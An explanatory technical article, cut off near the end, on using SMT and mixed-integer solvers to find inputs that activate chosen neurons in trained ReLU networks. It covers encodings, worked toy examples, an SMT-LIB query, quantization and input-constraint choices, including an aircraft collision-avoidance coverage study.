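# Using SMT solvers to find inputs that activate chosen neurons in a trained network, and what formal coverage analysis can show

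## Neuron coverage and SMT solvers

Neuron coverage measures how thoroughly a set of test inputs exercises a neural network. It is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one of the inputs. Researchers took the idea from software testing, where engineers measure how much of a program their tests execute. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is an automated reasoning tool that decides whether a set of formulas combining logic and arithmetic can all be true at once.

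SMT solvers are relevant to neuron coverage when testing leaves a neuron inactive. Suppose a tester runs ten thousand images through an image classifier and one neuron outputs zero on every image. The test set may lack an image that would activate the neuron, in which case the neuron's contribution to the output is untested. Or there may be no permitted image that can activate it, in which case adding images won't help. The test results would be the same in both cases. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) encountered this difficulty in *DeepXplore*, the paper that introduced neuron coverage. When they timed how long their tool took to reach full coverage, they excluded layers containing neurons they found "very hard to activate". They did not establish whether any valid input could activate those neurons.

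### What a neuron computes

A fully connected network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel, and the output layer gives the result, such as one score for each possible label. The layers in between are the hidden layers. Every neuron after the input layer takes the outputs of all the neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant called the bias. Training sets the weights and biases, and after training they are fixed numbers. The resulting sum is the neuron's pre-activation. If a₁ to aₙ are the outputs of the previous layer, the pre-activation of neuron i is

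zᵢ = wᵢ₁a₁ + wᵢ₂a₂ + … + wᵢₙaₙ + bᵢ

A hidden neuron then applies an activation function to this sum. A very common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes positive values on unchanged and replaces everything else with zero:

hᵢ = max(0, zᵢ)

Without the ReLU, the weighted sums would combine into one linear formula, however many layers the network had. The ReLU also makes the network hard to reason about, because each hidden neuron behaves in one of two ways depending on the input.

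*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden layers of three neurons each. All biases are zero. Neurons 1 to 3 form the first hidden layer and neurons 4 to 6 form the second. The calculations below give each neuron's pre-activation for two pairs of input values.

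| Neuron | Pre-activation | Value at x = (0, 1) | Value at x = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | −2x₂ | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | −x₁ + x₂ | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 2h₁ − 7h₂ + h₃ | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 3h₁ + 6h₂ − 5h₃ | −2 | 12 |
| 6 | −h₁ + 4h₂ + 9h₃ | 8 | −4 |

The input (0, 1) makes the pre-activations of neurons 1, 3, 4 and 6 positive. The input (1, 0) does the same for neurons 1, 4 and 5.

### Neuron coverage

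Pei and colleagues call a neuron activated when its output exceeds a threshold t, such as zero. The neuron coverage of a test set is the fraction of the network's neurons that at least one of its inputs activates. The formula in the paper says "for all" inputs, but the surrounding text clearly means "for at least one". Later authors usually count only hidden neurons. By that count, a test set containing only (0, 1) covers four of the toy network's six hidden neurons, or 67%. Adding (1, 0) also activates neuron 5, which raises coverage to 83%.

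The threshold is a free choice, and a higher one makes neurons harder to activate. In some experiments, Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer's outputs to lie between 0 and 1 and set the threshold at 0.75, so whether a neuron counts as activated depends on the values of the other neurons in its layer. Zero is the natural threshold for a ReLU, because its output is zero until its pre-activation rises above zero, but definitions differ on whether a value of exactly zero counts as activated. In *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) treat a ReLU as activated whenever its output equals its pre-activation, including when both are zero, so the input (1, 0) covers neuron 2 of the toy network. The stricter rule used from here on requires a value above zero, so that input does not cover the neuron.

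Neuron coverage was modeled on statement coverage, which Pezzè and Young (2007) define as the number of statements a test set executes divided by the number of statements in the program. Statement coverage matters because a test can reveal a fault in a statement only by executing it. Counting statements doesn't help with a neural network, because a single input typically runs every line of the network's code, but different inputs activate different neurons. Pei and colleagues justify counting neurons instead on the grounds that a neuron whose output is zero has no effect on the neurons after it, so a test that leaves it at zero has not exercised whatever it learned in training. The analogy is loose, because the network computes every neuron on every input, and "not covered" means only that a neuron's output was zero.

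Still, one habit from software testing carries over well to neural networks. The textbook chapter *Structural Testing* recommends treating an unmet coverage target more as a hint about which test to write next than as a fault in the test set. A programmer who sees that a statement has never run will look for an input that reaches it, and sometimes finds that none exists because the code is dead. A tester can likewise look for an input that activates a neuron no test has activated, but can't tell from the source code whether one exists.

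Neuron coverage has since become its own research field. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) review 89 papers in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* and trace the field back to 2017. Researchers have proposed many finer measures, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) applies these to language models. Researchers still disagree about what a good measure should look like. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) take up this dispute over one recent proposal in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*.

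### The coverage requirement

Full coverage, in the wording of *TensorFuzz* (2018), a paper on testing networks with automatically mutated inputs, means that for every hidden unit there is some input on which that unit has a positive value. The sentence breaks up into one demand per neuron, and Sun and colleagues write each demand as a logical formula of its own. For neuron i it reads:

there exists a valid input x with zᵢ(x) > 0

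Here zᵢ(x) is the pre-activation of neuron i on input x, and "valid" means that x meets the input constraints, for example that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. This condition is the coverage requirement for neuron i. Neuron coverage is the fraction of these requirements that the test set meets.

A single valid input with zᵢ(x) > 0 proves that the requirement for neuron i can be met. For neuron 5 of the toy network, (1, 0) is such an input, as a few multiplications confirm. Refuting a requirement means showing that every valid input has zᵢ(x) ≤ 0. Since this network has infinitely many valid inputs, no collection of examples can establish that, and the proof needs an argument that covers them all. For neuron 2, the pre-activation is −2x₂, which is never positive because x₂ is never negative. Neuron 2 is therefore unreachable, and the highest coverage any test set for this network can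 attain is 83%. This result depends on the input constraints, since neuron 2 would have a pre-activation of 2 if x₂ could be −1.

Neuron 2 is easy to analyze because it is in the first hidden layer, where each pre-activation is a linear formula in the inputs. Deeper neurons are harder because their inputs have passed through ReLUs. Neuron 6, for example, has pre-activation −h₁ + 4h₂ + 9h₃. We already know that h₂ is always zero and h₁ is always 4x₁ + x₂, but h₃ depends on whether neuron 3 is active. If x₂ is no larger than x₁, neuron 3 outputs zero, and the pre-activation of neuron 6 is −4x₁ − x₂, which cannot be positive. If x₂ is larger than x₁, neuron 3 outputs x₂ − x₁, and the pre-activation is 8x₂ − 13x₁, which is positive whenever x₁ is small enough. So neuron 6 is reachable, but showing this required solving the two cases separately.

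With n ReLUs ahead of the neuron, there can be up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations, though many will be contradictory. According to Sun and colleagues, checking whether a given test set meets a requirement is fast, but deciding whether any test set could meet it is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case.

### What an SMT solver does

Questions of this shape, with a few either-or choices and some arithmetic attached to each, are what SMT solvers are for. Microsoft's *Basic Commands*, a guide to the company's solver Z3, includes a pair of equations that shows the principle:

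x + y = 10

x + 2y = 20

The user enters both lines, declares x and y to be whole numbers and asks whether the lines can hold together. They can, with x = 0 and y = 10. The guide follows this with another pair:

3x + y = 10

2x + 2y = 21

No whole numbers work here, because 2x + 2y is always even and 21 is odd. Trying values one by one would never prove this. The answer also depends on the type of number the user declares. If fractions are allowed, x = −0.25 and y = 10.75 satisfy both equations. "Modulo theories" means that the solver checks formulas against a background theory, such as that of whole numbers or real numbers, which fixes what the symbols mean.

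The logical part of an SMT problem comes from words such as "or" and "not". *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) gives a small example in which x and y are numbers and c is either true or false. The constraints are that x > 0 or c, that y > 0 or c, and that x ≤ 0 or not c. If c is true, the first two constraints are satisfied and x must be zero or less. If c is false, x and y must both be positive. A ReLU has the same structure, with its on or off state in place of c and different arithmetic for each state.

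Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli (2026), in *The SMT-LIB Standard*, which defines the common input language for these programs, set out the answers that a solver may give:

- **Satisfiable** means that the solver has found values that make every formula true. The user can ask to see them. In a coverage query they include a concrete input that activates the target neuron (the neuron the query is about), and this input is called a witness.
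- **Unsatisfiable** means that the solver has established that no such values exist. Some solvers can also print a proof.
- **Unknown** means that the search was inconclusive, because the solver ran out of time or memory, or because its method is incomplete for formulas of that kind.

An SMT solver can prove statements about all inputs because, as Barrett and colleagues explain, a formula holds in every case exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. To prove that neuron 2 never activates, we use the solver to search for a valid input that activates it. The query combines the constraints 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 with −2x₂ > 0. The last formula requires x₂ to be negative, which the constraints forbid, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". This proves that z₂(x) ≤ 0 for every valid input.

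Verification research, which tries to prove properties of networks, uses the same terms. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a problem as satisfiable if some input produces an output with the property in question, and unsatisfiable if none does. Verifiers usually want to show that a network never misbehaves, so they hope for "unsatisfiable", and a solution is a counterexample. A tester who wants coverage has more use for a solution, since it is the missing test. But either definite answer settles whether any input can activate the silent neuron.

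Random sampling can show that a neuron can be activated, but not that it can't. It draws valid inputs at random, runs the network on each and records which neurons respond. Any input that activates the target neuron is as good a witness as one from a solver. If none does, the question remains open. On the toy network, an input drawn uniformly from the permitted square activates neuron 6 about 31% of the time and neuron 5 about 94% of the time, so a handful of draws will normally bring coverage to 83%. Coverage stays there because no permitted input activates neuron 2. Even after a million draws, the results for neuron 2 would look much like those for a neuron that responds to one input in a billion.

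Ordinary software also has such narrow conditions. Pei and colleagues use the example of a program whose bug appears only when the input is the hexadecimal number deadbeef. If inputs are 32-bit numbers, a random draw hits it about once in 4.3 billion tries, whereas a solver given the condition as a formula can find the value directly. Pei and colleagues' own tool follows the gradient, repeatedly nudging an input in the direction that raises the inactive neuron's value. This finds activating inputs faster than random sampling, but if the search stalls, such an input may still exist. The same is true if the solver returns "unknown".

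## Writing a trained network as a formula

An SMT solver takes formulas as input, so a tester has to turn the network into formulas before asking about a neuron. The trained weights and biases are constants in these formulas, and the unknowns are the inputs and everything the network computes from them. A network with two inputs and three hidden neurons is large enough to show each step:

| Neuron | Layer | Pre-activation | Output |
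|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | first hidden | z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.9 | a₁ = max(0, z₁) |
| a₂ | first hidden | z₂ = x₁ − x₂ | a₂ = max(0, z₂) |
| b | second hidden | zb = a₁ + a₂ − 1.05 | b = max(0, zb) |

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and each neuron goes by the name of its output.

### Variables and constraints

The encoding has one real-valued variable for each input and two for each hidden neuron: one for its pre-activation and one for its output. *MUC-G4* (2025), a paper on verifying compressed networks, sets up its variables this way. So did Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) in *Reluplex*, which presents an SMT solver built for ReLU networks. Four kinds of constraint tie the variables together:

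1. The input constraints state which inputs are valid. Here they are 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1.
2. Each pre-activation has one linear equation, such as z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.9, with the trained weights and bias written in as numbers.
3. Each ReLU becomes a choice between two cases. For a₁ it reads: (z₁ > 0 and a₁ = z₁) or (z₁ ≤ 0 and a₁ = 0).
4. The target condition states what the tester wants, for example z₁ > 0.

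The encoding is exact. Once x₁ and x₂ have values, the equation for z₁ allows only one value, which determines which of the two ReLU cases applies and therefore the value of a₁. The same holds for every later neuron, so the solver can choose only the inputs. Any solution it finds is a run of the network on a valid input that meets the target condition, and any valid input that activates the target gives a solution.

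The target condition must be a strict inequality, z > 0. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), most verification problems don't need strict inequalities, but coverage is an exception. Neuron 2 of the six-neuron toy network can never activate, but its pre-activation can equal zero, so the solver would return "satisfiable" for it if the condition were z ≥ 0.

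All of these constraints belong to linear real arithmetic, in which formulas may add variables and multiply them by constants but not by each other. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) includes a proof that satisfiability for ReLU networks in this setting is decidable, meaning that some procedure always ends with a correct yes or no. A solver with a complete method for this arithmetic returns "unknown" only if it runs out of time or memory.

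### Three queries

To activate neuron a₁, a valid input must satisfy x₁ + x₂ > 1.9. The query is satisfiable, and (1, 1) is one possible witness because it gives z₁ = 0.1.

A tester may also want a₁ and a₂ active on the same input, which requires both z₁ > 0 and z₂ > 0. The input (1, 1) no longer works because it makes z₂ zero, but (1, 0.95) gives both neurons a pre-activation of 0.05. Ordinary neuron coverage doesn't require neurons to be active together, so a test set containing (1, 1) and (1, 0) covers both by activating each on a different input. Conditions that can be satisfied separately may also be impossible to satisfy together. For example, a₁ > 0 and a₂ > 0.5 are each satisfiable, but x₁ − x₂ > 0.5 forces x₂ below 0.5, and then x₁ + x₂ can't reach 1.9.

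The query for neuron b asks for zb > 0. Its pre-activation depends on two ReLUs, so there are four cases to check:

| a₁ | a₂ | zb becomes | Upper limit on valid inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| active | inactive | x₁ + x₂ − 2.95 | −0.95 |
| inactive | active | x₁ − x₂ − 1.05 | −0.05 |
| active | active | 2x₁ − 2.95 | −0.95 |

No case allows a positive value, so the answer is "unsatisfiable" and neuron b is unreachable. The closest input is (1, 0), where a₁ + a₂ equals 1. The two outputs have maximums of 0.1 and 1, which add up to more than 1.05, but no single input attains both.

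Each row of the table is an activation pattern, a record of which neurons are active. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves that for any ReLU network, each pattern that can occur has its own region of the input space, bounded by flat surfaces, and the network computes a single linear formula within that region.

Some coverage measures concern pairs of inputs. One requires two images for which exactly one neuron in a layer differs in sign, and a chosen neuron in the next layer differs in sign too. A query for such a pair needs two copies of the network's variables, one for each image, with the same weights in both. In the example network, no pair can meet this requirement for neuron b, since its pre-activation is always negative.

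### Leaving out the rest of the network

Sun and colleagues point out that only neurons in earlier layers affect whether the target neuron is active. When asking about one neuron, the tester can therefore omit all later layers and the other neurons in the target's own layer. The tester can also omit the target's own ReLU, because the condition is on its pre-activation. These omissions don't change the answer, because whatever values the earlier neurons take, the values the network would compute satisfy the omitted equations. The omitted parts matter only if the tester adds a condition on them, such as a particular output label.

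The saving can be large. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, trained classifiers of handwritten digits with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of up to 100 neurons each, and 10 outputs. The full formula for the largest network has 89,400 weights and 200 ReLUs, but a query about one neuron in the second hidden layer needs only 78,500 of the weights and 100 of the ReLUs.

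A query about a neuron in the first hidden layer needs 784 weights and no ReLUs. If the only input constraints are separate limits on each pixel, the tester can find the neuron's highest possible pre-activation without a solver, by setting every pixel with a positive weight to its upper limit and every other pixel to its lower limit.

The formulas thus grow roughly in proportion to the number of weights, which can still be a burden. *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) encodes small networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations, and finds the dense layers manageable at that size but impractical for high-resolution models.

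### What the solver receives

The code below is the complete query for neuron b in the SMT-LIB language. Operators come before the values they apply to, so `(- x1 x2)` means x₁ − x₂.

```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const x1 Real)
(declare-const x2 Real)
(declare-const z1 Real)
(declare-const z2 Real)
(declare-const a1 Real)
(declare-const a2 Real)
(declare-const zb Real)
(assert (<= 0.0 x1 1.0))
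(assert (<= 0.0 x2 1.0))
(assert (= z1 (- (+ x1 x2) 1.9)))
(assert (= z2 (- x1 x2)))
(assert (= a1 (ite (> z1 0.0) z1 0.0)))
(assert (= a2 (ite (> z2 0.0) z2 0.0)))
(assert (= zb (- (+ a1 a2) 1.05)))
(assert (> zb 0.0))
(check-sat)
```

The first line selects linear real arithmetic. The term `ite` means "if-then-else" and expresses both cases of a ReLU compactly, setting a₁ to z₁ if z₁ is positive and to zero otherwise. Katz and colleagues wrote ReLUs this way in 2017 when they compared general SMT solvers with their own, and the 2026 work on physical equations still uses this encoding. To look for an input that activates neuron a₁, the tester replaces the last assertion with `(> z1 0.0)`. To look for one that activates both a₁ and a₂, the tester also adds `(> z2 0.0)`.

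A short program writes the formulas for a real network. In a blog tutorial, Zucker trains a network with hidden layers of 20 and 25 neurons to imitate a wavy curve, then copies the weights into the solver Z3. Zucker rewrites the Python function that computes the network, replacing the ReLU with Z3's "if", and calls it on a symbolic variable instead of a number to produce the formulas. Zucker then uses the solver to search for an input between −1 and 1 where the network's output differs from the curve by at least 0.5, and runs any input it finds through the original network. A coverage query would mainly need a different last condition. Zucker also reports that the Keras library stores its weight matrices transposed. Overlooking this caused an error message because the layers had different sizes, but with layers of equal size it could have produced formulas for a different network.

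The program can give each neuron its own variables, as in the listing, or substitute a neuron's formula wherever a later layer uses its output. Substitution uses fewer variables, but every neuron in the next layer then repeats the whole formula, so in a deep network the number of copies multiplies with each layer.

### The same network as a mixed-integer program

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is the optimization of a linear quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Its solvers are an alternative to SMT solvers for these queries. The basic form of MILP has no "or", so the encoding gives each ReLU an on/off variable δ that must be 0 or 1. It also needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the pre-activation. Each ReLU then becomes four inequalities:

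a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ uδ

a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

For neuron a₁, the sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so z₁ lies between −1.9 and 0.1. The last two inequalities become a₁ ≤ 0.1δ₁ and a₁ ≤ z₁ + 1.9(1 − δ₁). If δ₁ is 1, the second becomes a₁ ≤ z₁. Combined with a₁ ≥ z₁, this makes a₁ equal to z₁, and z₁ can't be negative because a₁ ≥ 0. If δ₁ is 0, the first becomes a₁ ≤ 0, so a₁ is zero and z₁ can't be positive. In each case the remaining inequality has no effect. Gokavarapu proves that the four inequalities describe a ReLU exactly, and that the SMT and MILP versions of a network always give the same yes-or-no answer, provided the limits are valid.

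If someone entered 0.05 as the upper limit for z₁, the formulas would exclude (1, 1) and every other input where z₁ is above 0.05, and a query might return "unsatisfiable" even though a witness exists. Instead of calculating limits, Katz and colleagues used one very large constant, usually written M, for every neuron. This is safe as long as M exceeds every value that can occur, but tight limits strengthen the formulation.

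*Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability* (Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha, 2025) compares the form with limits to another way of writing the on/off choice, which splits each pre-activation into a positive part a and a negative part s, so that z = a − s. Each value of the on/off variable forces one of the parts to zero. At the input (1, 0), for example, z₁ is −0.9, so a₁ is 0 and s₁ is 0.9. The form with limits needs one fewer variable per neuron. On networks with two layers and tens of neurons, it took up to 18% less time to build, including the time to calculate the limits. Solving then took about as long with either form, which surprised Carvalho and colleagues.

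When z₁ is exactly zero, δ₁ can be either 0 or 1, so δ₁ = 1 doesn't show that the neuron is activated. The target condition has to be a strict inequality on z₁ itself, which MILP solvers don't accept. The usual solution is to maximize the pre-activation and check whether the result is above zero. Serra and colleagues do this to find neurons they can delete without changing the network's output. They stop as soon as the solver finds a positive value or proves that the maximum is negative. Letting the solver finish gives the maximum itself, which shows whether the neuron can be activated at any given threshold. The maximum for b is −0.05. For a₁ it is 0.1, so a₁ is reachable at any threshold below 0.1 and unreachable at any higher one. *DeepTest* (2017), a paper on testing self-driving car software, used a threshold of 0.2 in all its experiments. At that threshold, the target condition for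 a₁ would be z₁ > 0.2 and the answer would be "unsatisfiable".

### Other activation functions

Other activation functions made of straight pieces can be encoded by cases in the same way as the ReLU. The leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small constant α instead of replacing them with zero, so its second case becomes z ≤ 0 and a = αz. *SART* (2026), a paper on reducing the number of on/off variables, represents such functions with the single formula pz + q|z| + r. For the leaky ReLU, p is (1 + α)/2, q is (1 − α)/2 and r is 0.

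Curved activation functions are harder to write as formulas. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) lists the ReLU, the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, as the most common choices. The last two are curved, and neither has a finite description in linear arithmetic. *SART* does not offer complete support for tanh, on the grounds that arithmetic with such functions is undecidable in general. A solver for nonlinear arithmetic may still answer a particular query, but no method can be guaranteed to answer every query.

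The condition on the target neuron stays linear even if the neuron uses sigmoid or tanh, because both functions always rise as z rises. For example, a sigmoid's output exceeds 0.2 exactly when z exceeds about −1.39. Only curved functions in earlier layers need special treatment. A threshold of zero would be useless for sigmoid neurons, since their output is always positive and any input would cover every one of them.

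One such treatment replaces the curve with a band that contains it. Suppose neuron a₂ used tanh instead of a ReLU. Since z₂ lies between −1 and 1, a₂ would lie between −0.77 and 0.77, and the encoding could state only those bounds. Then a₁ + a₂ is at most 0.87, so neuron b is still unreachable. This conclusion holds for the true network because the looser formulas allow everything the network can do, plus some things it can't. A "satisfiable" result is less reliable for the same reason. If the bias of b were −0.8, the solver could return the input (1, 1) with a₂ = 0.77, but the network computes a₂ = tanh(0) = 0 there and b stays inactive. Running the network on the returned input exposes the error. Sloping lines that follow the curve more closely make such false solutions rarer.

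*Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks* (Sena, Alves and colleagues, 2020) replaces the sigmoid with a lookup table instead. The table covers inputs from −20 to 20 in steps of 0.01, and returns 0 below that range and 1 above it. The solver's answers are exact for a network that uses the table when it runs, but approximate for one that computes the true sigmoid.

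### Quantized networks

The encodings so far treat every value as a real number with unlimited precision. Many deployed networks are quantized, meaning they store numbers in a small, fixed number of bits. An SMT solver can represent these numbers directly as bit-vectors, which are variables with a fixed number of bits. Bit-vector arithmetic can reproduce the hardware's rounding and overflow.

Rounding can change whether a network meets a requirement. Sena and colleagues give the example of a small network that computes max(0, 2x − 3y) + max(0, x + 4y) and must output at least 2.7. With x = 0.749 and y = 0.498, exact arithmetic gives 2.745. With only six binary digits after the point, the result is about 2.687, which is too low.

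The same can happen to a coverage query. Suppose the example network rounds every number to the nearest multiple of one eighth. The bias −1.9 becomes −1.875, and only 81 inputs exist. One input, (1, 1), still activates neuron a₁. Since z₂ is zero at that input, the query for a₁ and a₂ together, which was satisfiable over the real numbers, becomes unsatisfiable. Neuron b remains unreachable, though its bias rounds to −1 and its highest pre-activation rises from −0.05 to zero.

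Most networks that aren't quantized run in floating-point arithmetic, which SMT-LIB can also express. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) uses real arithmetic instead, because sound solving is much harder with floating-point numbers. Real arithmetic ignores rounding errors, which affect what an answer proves about the running network.

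### Fixing and guiding hidden neurons

A tester who already has an input can use its activation pattern to simplify the query. Sun and colleagues keep every neuron before the target's layer in the state it has on an existing test, and require only the target to change. The formulas then contain no "or", so linear programming can solve them efficiently. But the query covers only one pattern, which for neuron b would be one row of the four-row table.

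The September 2026 paper by Kolárik and colleagues makes this a separate choice for each neuron. Its purpose is to explain classifications. Starting from a sample input, it seeks a condition that the sample meets and that guarantees the same label for every input meeting it. The basic encoding is the if-then-else form shown above, with an added requirement that the network choose a different label. On top of this, the user can treat a hidden neuron in two ways:

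- **Fixing** a neuron keeps only the case that applies to the sample and adds the condition under which it applies. One of their examples has a hidden neuron with pre-activation −x₁ + x₂ − x₃ and the sample (1, 1, 3). The pre-activation is −3, so the encoding sets the neuron's output to zero and adds −x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≤ 0.
- **Guiding** a neuron keeps both cases but makes the solver try the sample's case first. The encoding adds a new true-or-false variable g and the rule that if g is true, the neuron is in the preferred state. The solver starts by trying g as true. If that leads to a contradiction, it can make g false, and the rule no longer has any effect.

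In a coverage query, guiding would affect only the time it takes to find an answer, while fixing can change the answer itself. If the bias of b were −0.05 instead of −1.05, the input (1, 0) would activate b. But if a tester fixed both earlier neurons as inactive, as they are at (0, 0), the target condition would reduce to −0.05 > 0 and the solver would return "unsatisfiable". That answer applies only to inputs where both neurons are inactive. A witness found with fixed neurons is still genuine, provided the query includes the added conditions.

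Kolárik and colleagues tested these options on fully connected networks with 50 neurons per hidden layer, using 100 sample inputs for each dataset. On networks that predict heart-attack risk, the basic encoding never finished within five minutes when there were more than four hidden layers. Guiding every neuron scaled substantially better while still encoding the whole network. Fixing every neuron was fastest on the medical data, but some queries timed out on deeper networks for two of the three image datasets. A mixed approach left open the neurons whose state differed between the sample and a slightly altered input with another label, and fixed the rest. It usually ranked first or second. All the queries were unsatisfiable by design and started from a known input, so the speedups may not carry over to a search for an input that activates a silent neuron.

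## Choosing the constraints on the input

Neuron b of the example network is unreachable when both inputs lie between 0 and 1, but reachable if x₁ may go as high as 1.1. The input (1.1, 0) leaves a₁ at zero and gives a₂ the value 1.1, so the pre-activation of b is 0.05 and the query is satisfiable. Because b becomes reachable as soon as the upper limit on x₁ passes 1.05, a tester who calls b unreachable has to state which inputs count as valid.

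Adding constraints can only remove inputs. If no input activates a neuron under loose constraints, none will under stricter ones, and an input that activates it under strict constraints is still allowed under looser ones. It therefore makes sense to start with loose constraints, which are simple to write down. If the solver answers "unsatisfiable", the tester doesn't need to try stricter constraints. If it returns an activating input, the tester has to judge whether the network could ever receive such an input, and may have to run the solver again with stricter constraints.

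### Ranges and whole numbers

The simplest constraint is a range for each input, lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ. It adds little to the solver's work because it introduces two linear inequalities per input and no either-or choices. The ranges are also the starting point for calculating the limits that a mixed-integer encoding needs on every neuron.

The range has to match the values the network receives, which may differ from those stored in the image file. Many programs rescale images first, for example by subtracting 0.5 from each pixel and dividing by 0.5. The valid range is then −1 to 1, and a tester who enters 0 to 1 excludes the darker half of the values.

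Small violations of a range matter too. VNN-COMP, an annual contest for network verifiers, used to accept solutions that broke the constraints by a small tolerance. Since 2026, it has required solutions to meet the input constraints exactly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a tolerance enlarges the set of valid inputs and can turn an unsatisfiable problem into a satisfiable one, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct.

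For images, constraining each pixel only to a range allows far too many meaningless inputs. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, trained a classifier on handwritten digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, then used a solver to look for images that it labels as a 7 or an 8 with low confidence. When the only constraint was a range for each pixel, the solver returned images that looked like noise. A coverage query under the same constraints can easily return noise too, since nearly all combinations of pixel values are noise. Such a witness proves that the neuron can be activated, but it is a poor test because nobody can say what label the network should have given it.

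Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. A tester can add this as a constraint by writing each input as xᵢ = kᵢ/255, where kᵢ is that whole number. Every witness is then an image that a file can store, though it may still be noise. This adds one whole-number variable per pixel, or 784 for a standard image of a handwritten digit, and such variables make linear constraints much harder to solve. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a new version of the language used to write the competition's queries. Unlike the old version, it lets a query declare whether an input is an integer or a floating-point number. A query can also refer to hidden layers, as coverage queries must.

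A faster approach is to solve the query with real numbers first. If the answer is "unsatisfiable", it holds for whole-number pixels as well. If the solver returns a witness, the tester can round it and run the network on the result, which often works but not always. In the example network, the input (0.9505, 0.95) activates both a₁ and a₂, each with a pre-activation of 0.0005. Rounding to the nearest of the 256 brightness levels turns both values into 242/255, which activates neither neuron. Other pairs of levels do activate both, so a rounded witness can fail even when a valid whole-number input exists.

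### Relations between inputs

A range limits each input separately, whereas a linear constraint can limit several inputs together. For example, Serra and colleagues tried a bound on the total brightness of an image, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ S, on handwritten digits. In the two-input network, the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5 would make neuron a₁ unreachable, since a₁ activates only when the sum exceeds 1.9.

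A linear constraint across pixels, such as a bound on brightness, adds one inequality and no either-or choices. But the tester can no longer choose each pixel's value separately, so the solver-free shortcut for first-layer neurons no longer works, and finding such a neuron's highest pre-activation takes linear programming. A brightness bound prevents the witness from being a mostly white image, but it still allows many images that look like noise.

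Relations are more useful when the inputs are physical quantities. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, April 2026) works them out for VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots on vertical maneuvers to avoid another aircraft. The paper responds to a demand from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency that applicants show their tests cover the whole operational design domain (ODD), meaning all the conditions in which the system will operate. The agency does not prescribe how.

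The method starts with a range for each variable and divides it into bins:

| Variable | Range | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the other aircraft relative to one's own (h) | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Time to closest approach (τ) | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
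| Previous advice given | nine possible values | 9 |

Multiplying the bin counts gives about 55.3 million combinations. Stefani and colleagues cut this to 192,000 by giving the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed one bin each. Their reasons were that the previous advice doesn't describe the geometry of the encounter and that the other aircraft flies level in all their scenarios.

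Next they derived a limit from the physics of flight. They count a vertical gap of 100 feet or less as a near collision. The aircraft can close the gap by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53.3 feet per second, so a near collision is possible only if

|h| ≤ 100 + 53.3τ

With five seconds left, the limit is about 367 feet. With more than about 26 seconds left, it exceeds 1,500 feet and excludes nothing. A second rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Together the two rules leave 76,416 combinations, about 60% fewer than without them.

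Stefani and colleagues then checked 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations against this list. The data covered only 2,001 of the combinations, or 2.6%, which is unsurprising because those simulations weren't designed for coverage. Their script lists the missing combinations, and each can become a new test scenario. They call the study a proof of concept and point out that one scenario for a combination shows only that it was tested, not that the network behaves correctly there.

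The study counts combinations of inputs, not neurons, and doesn't use a solver, but its constraints would be easy to add to a solver query. The altitude limit becomes two linear inequalities, one for each sign of h. The rule about moving apart needs an "or" for each sign. For example, either the other aircraft is not above, or one's own aircraft is not descending. These two choices add little to a query that already encodes hundreds of ReLUs. Any input the solver found would be an encounter that an engineer can read and simulate.

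### Distance from a real example

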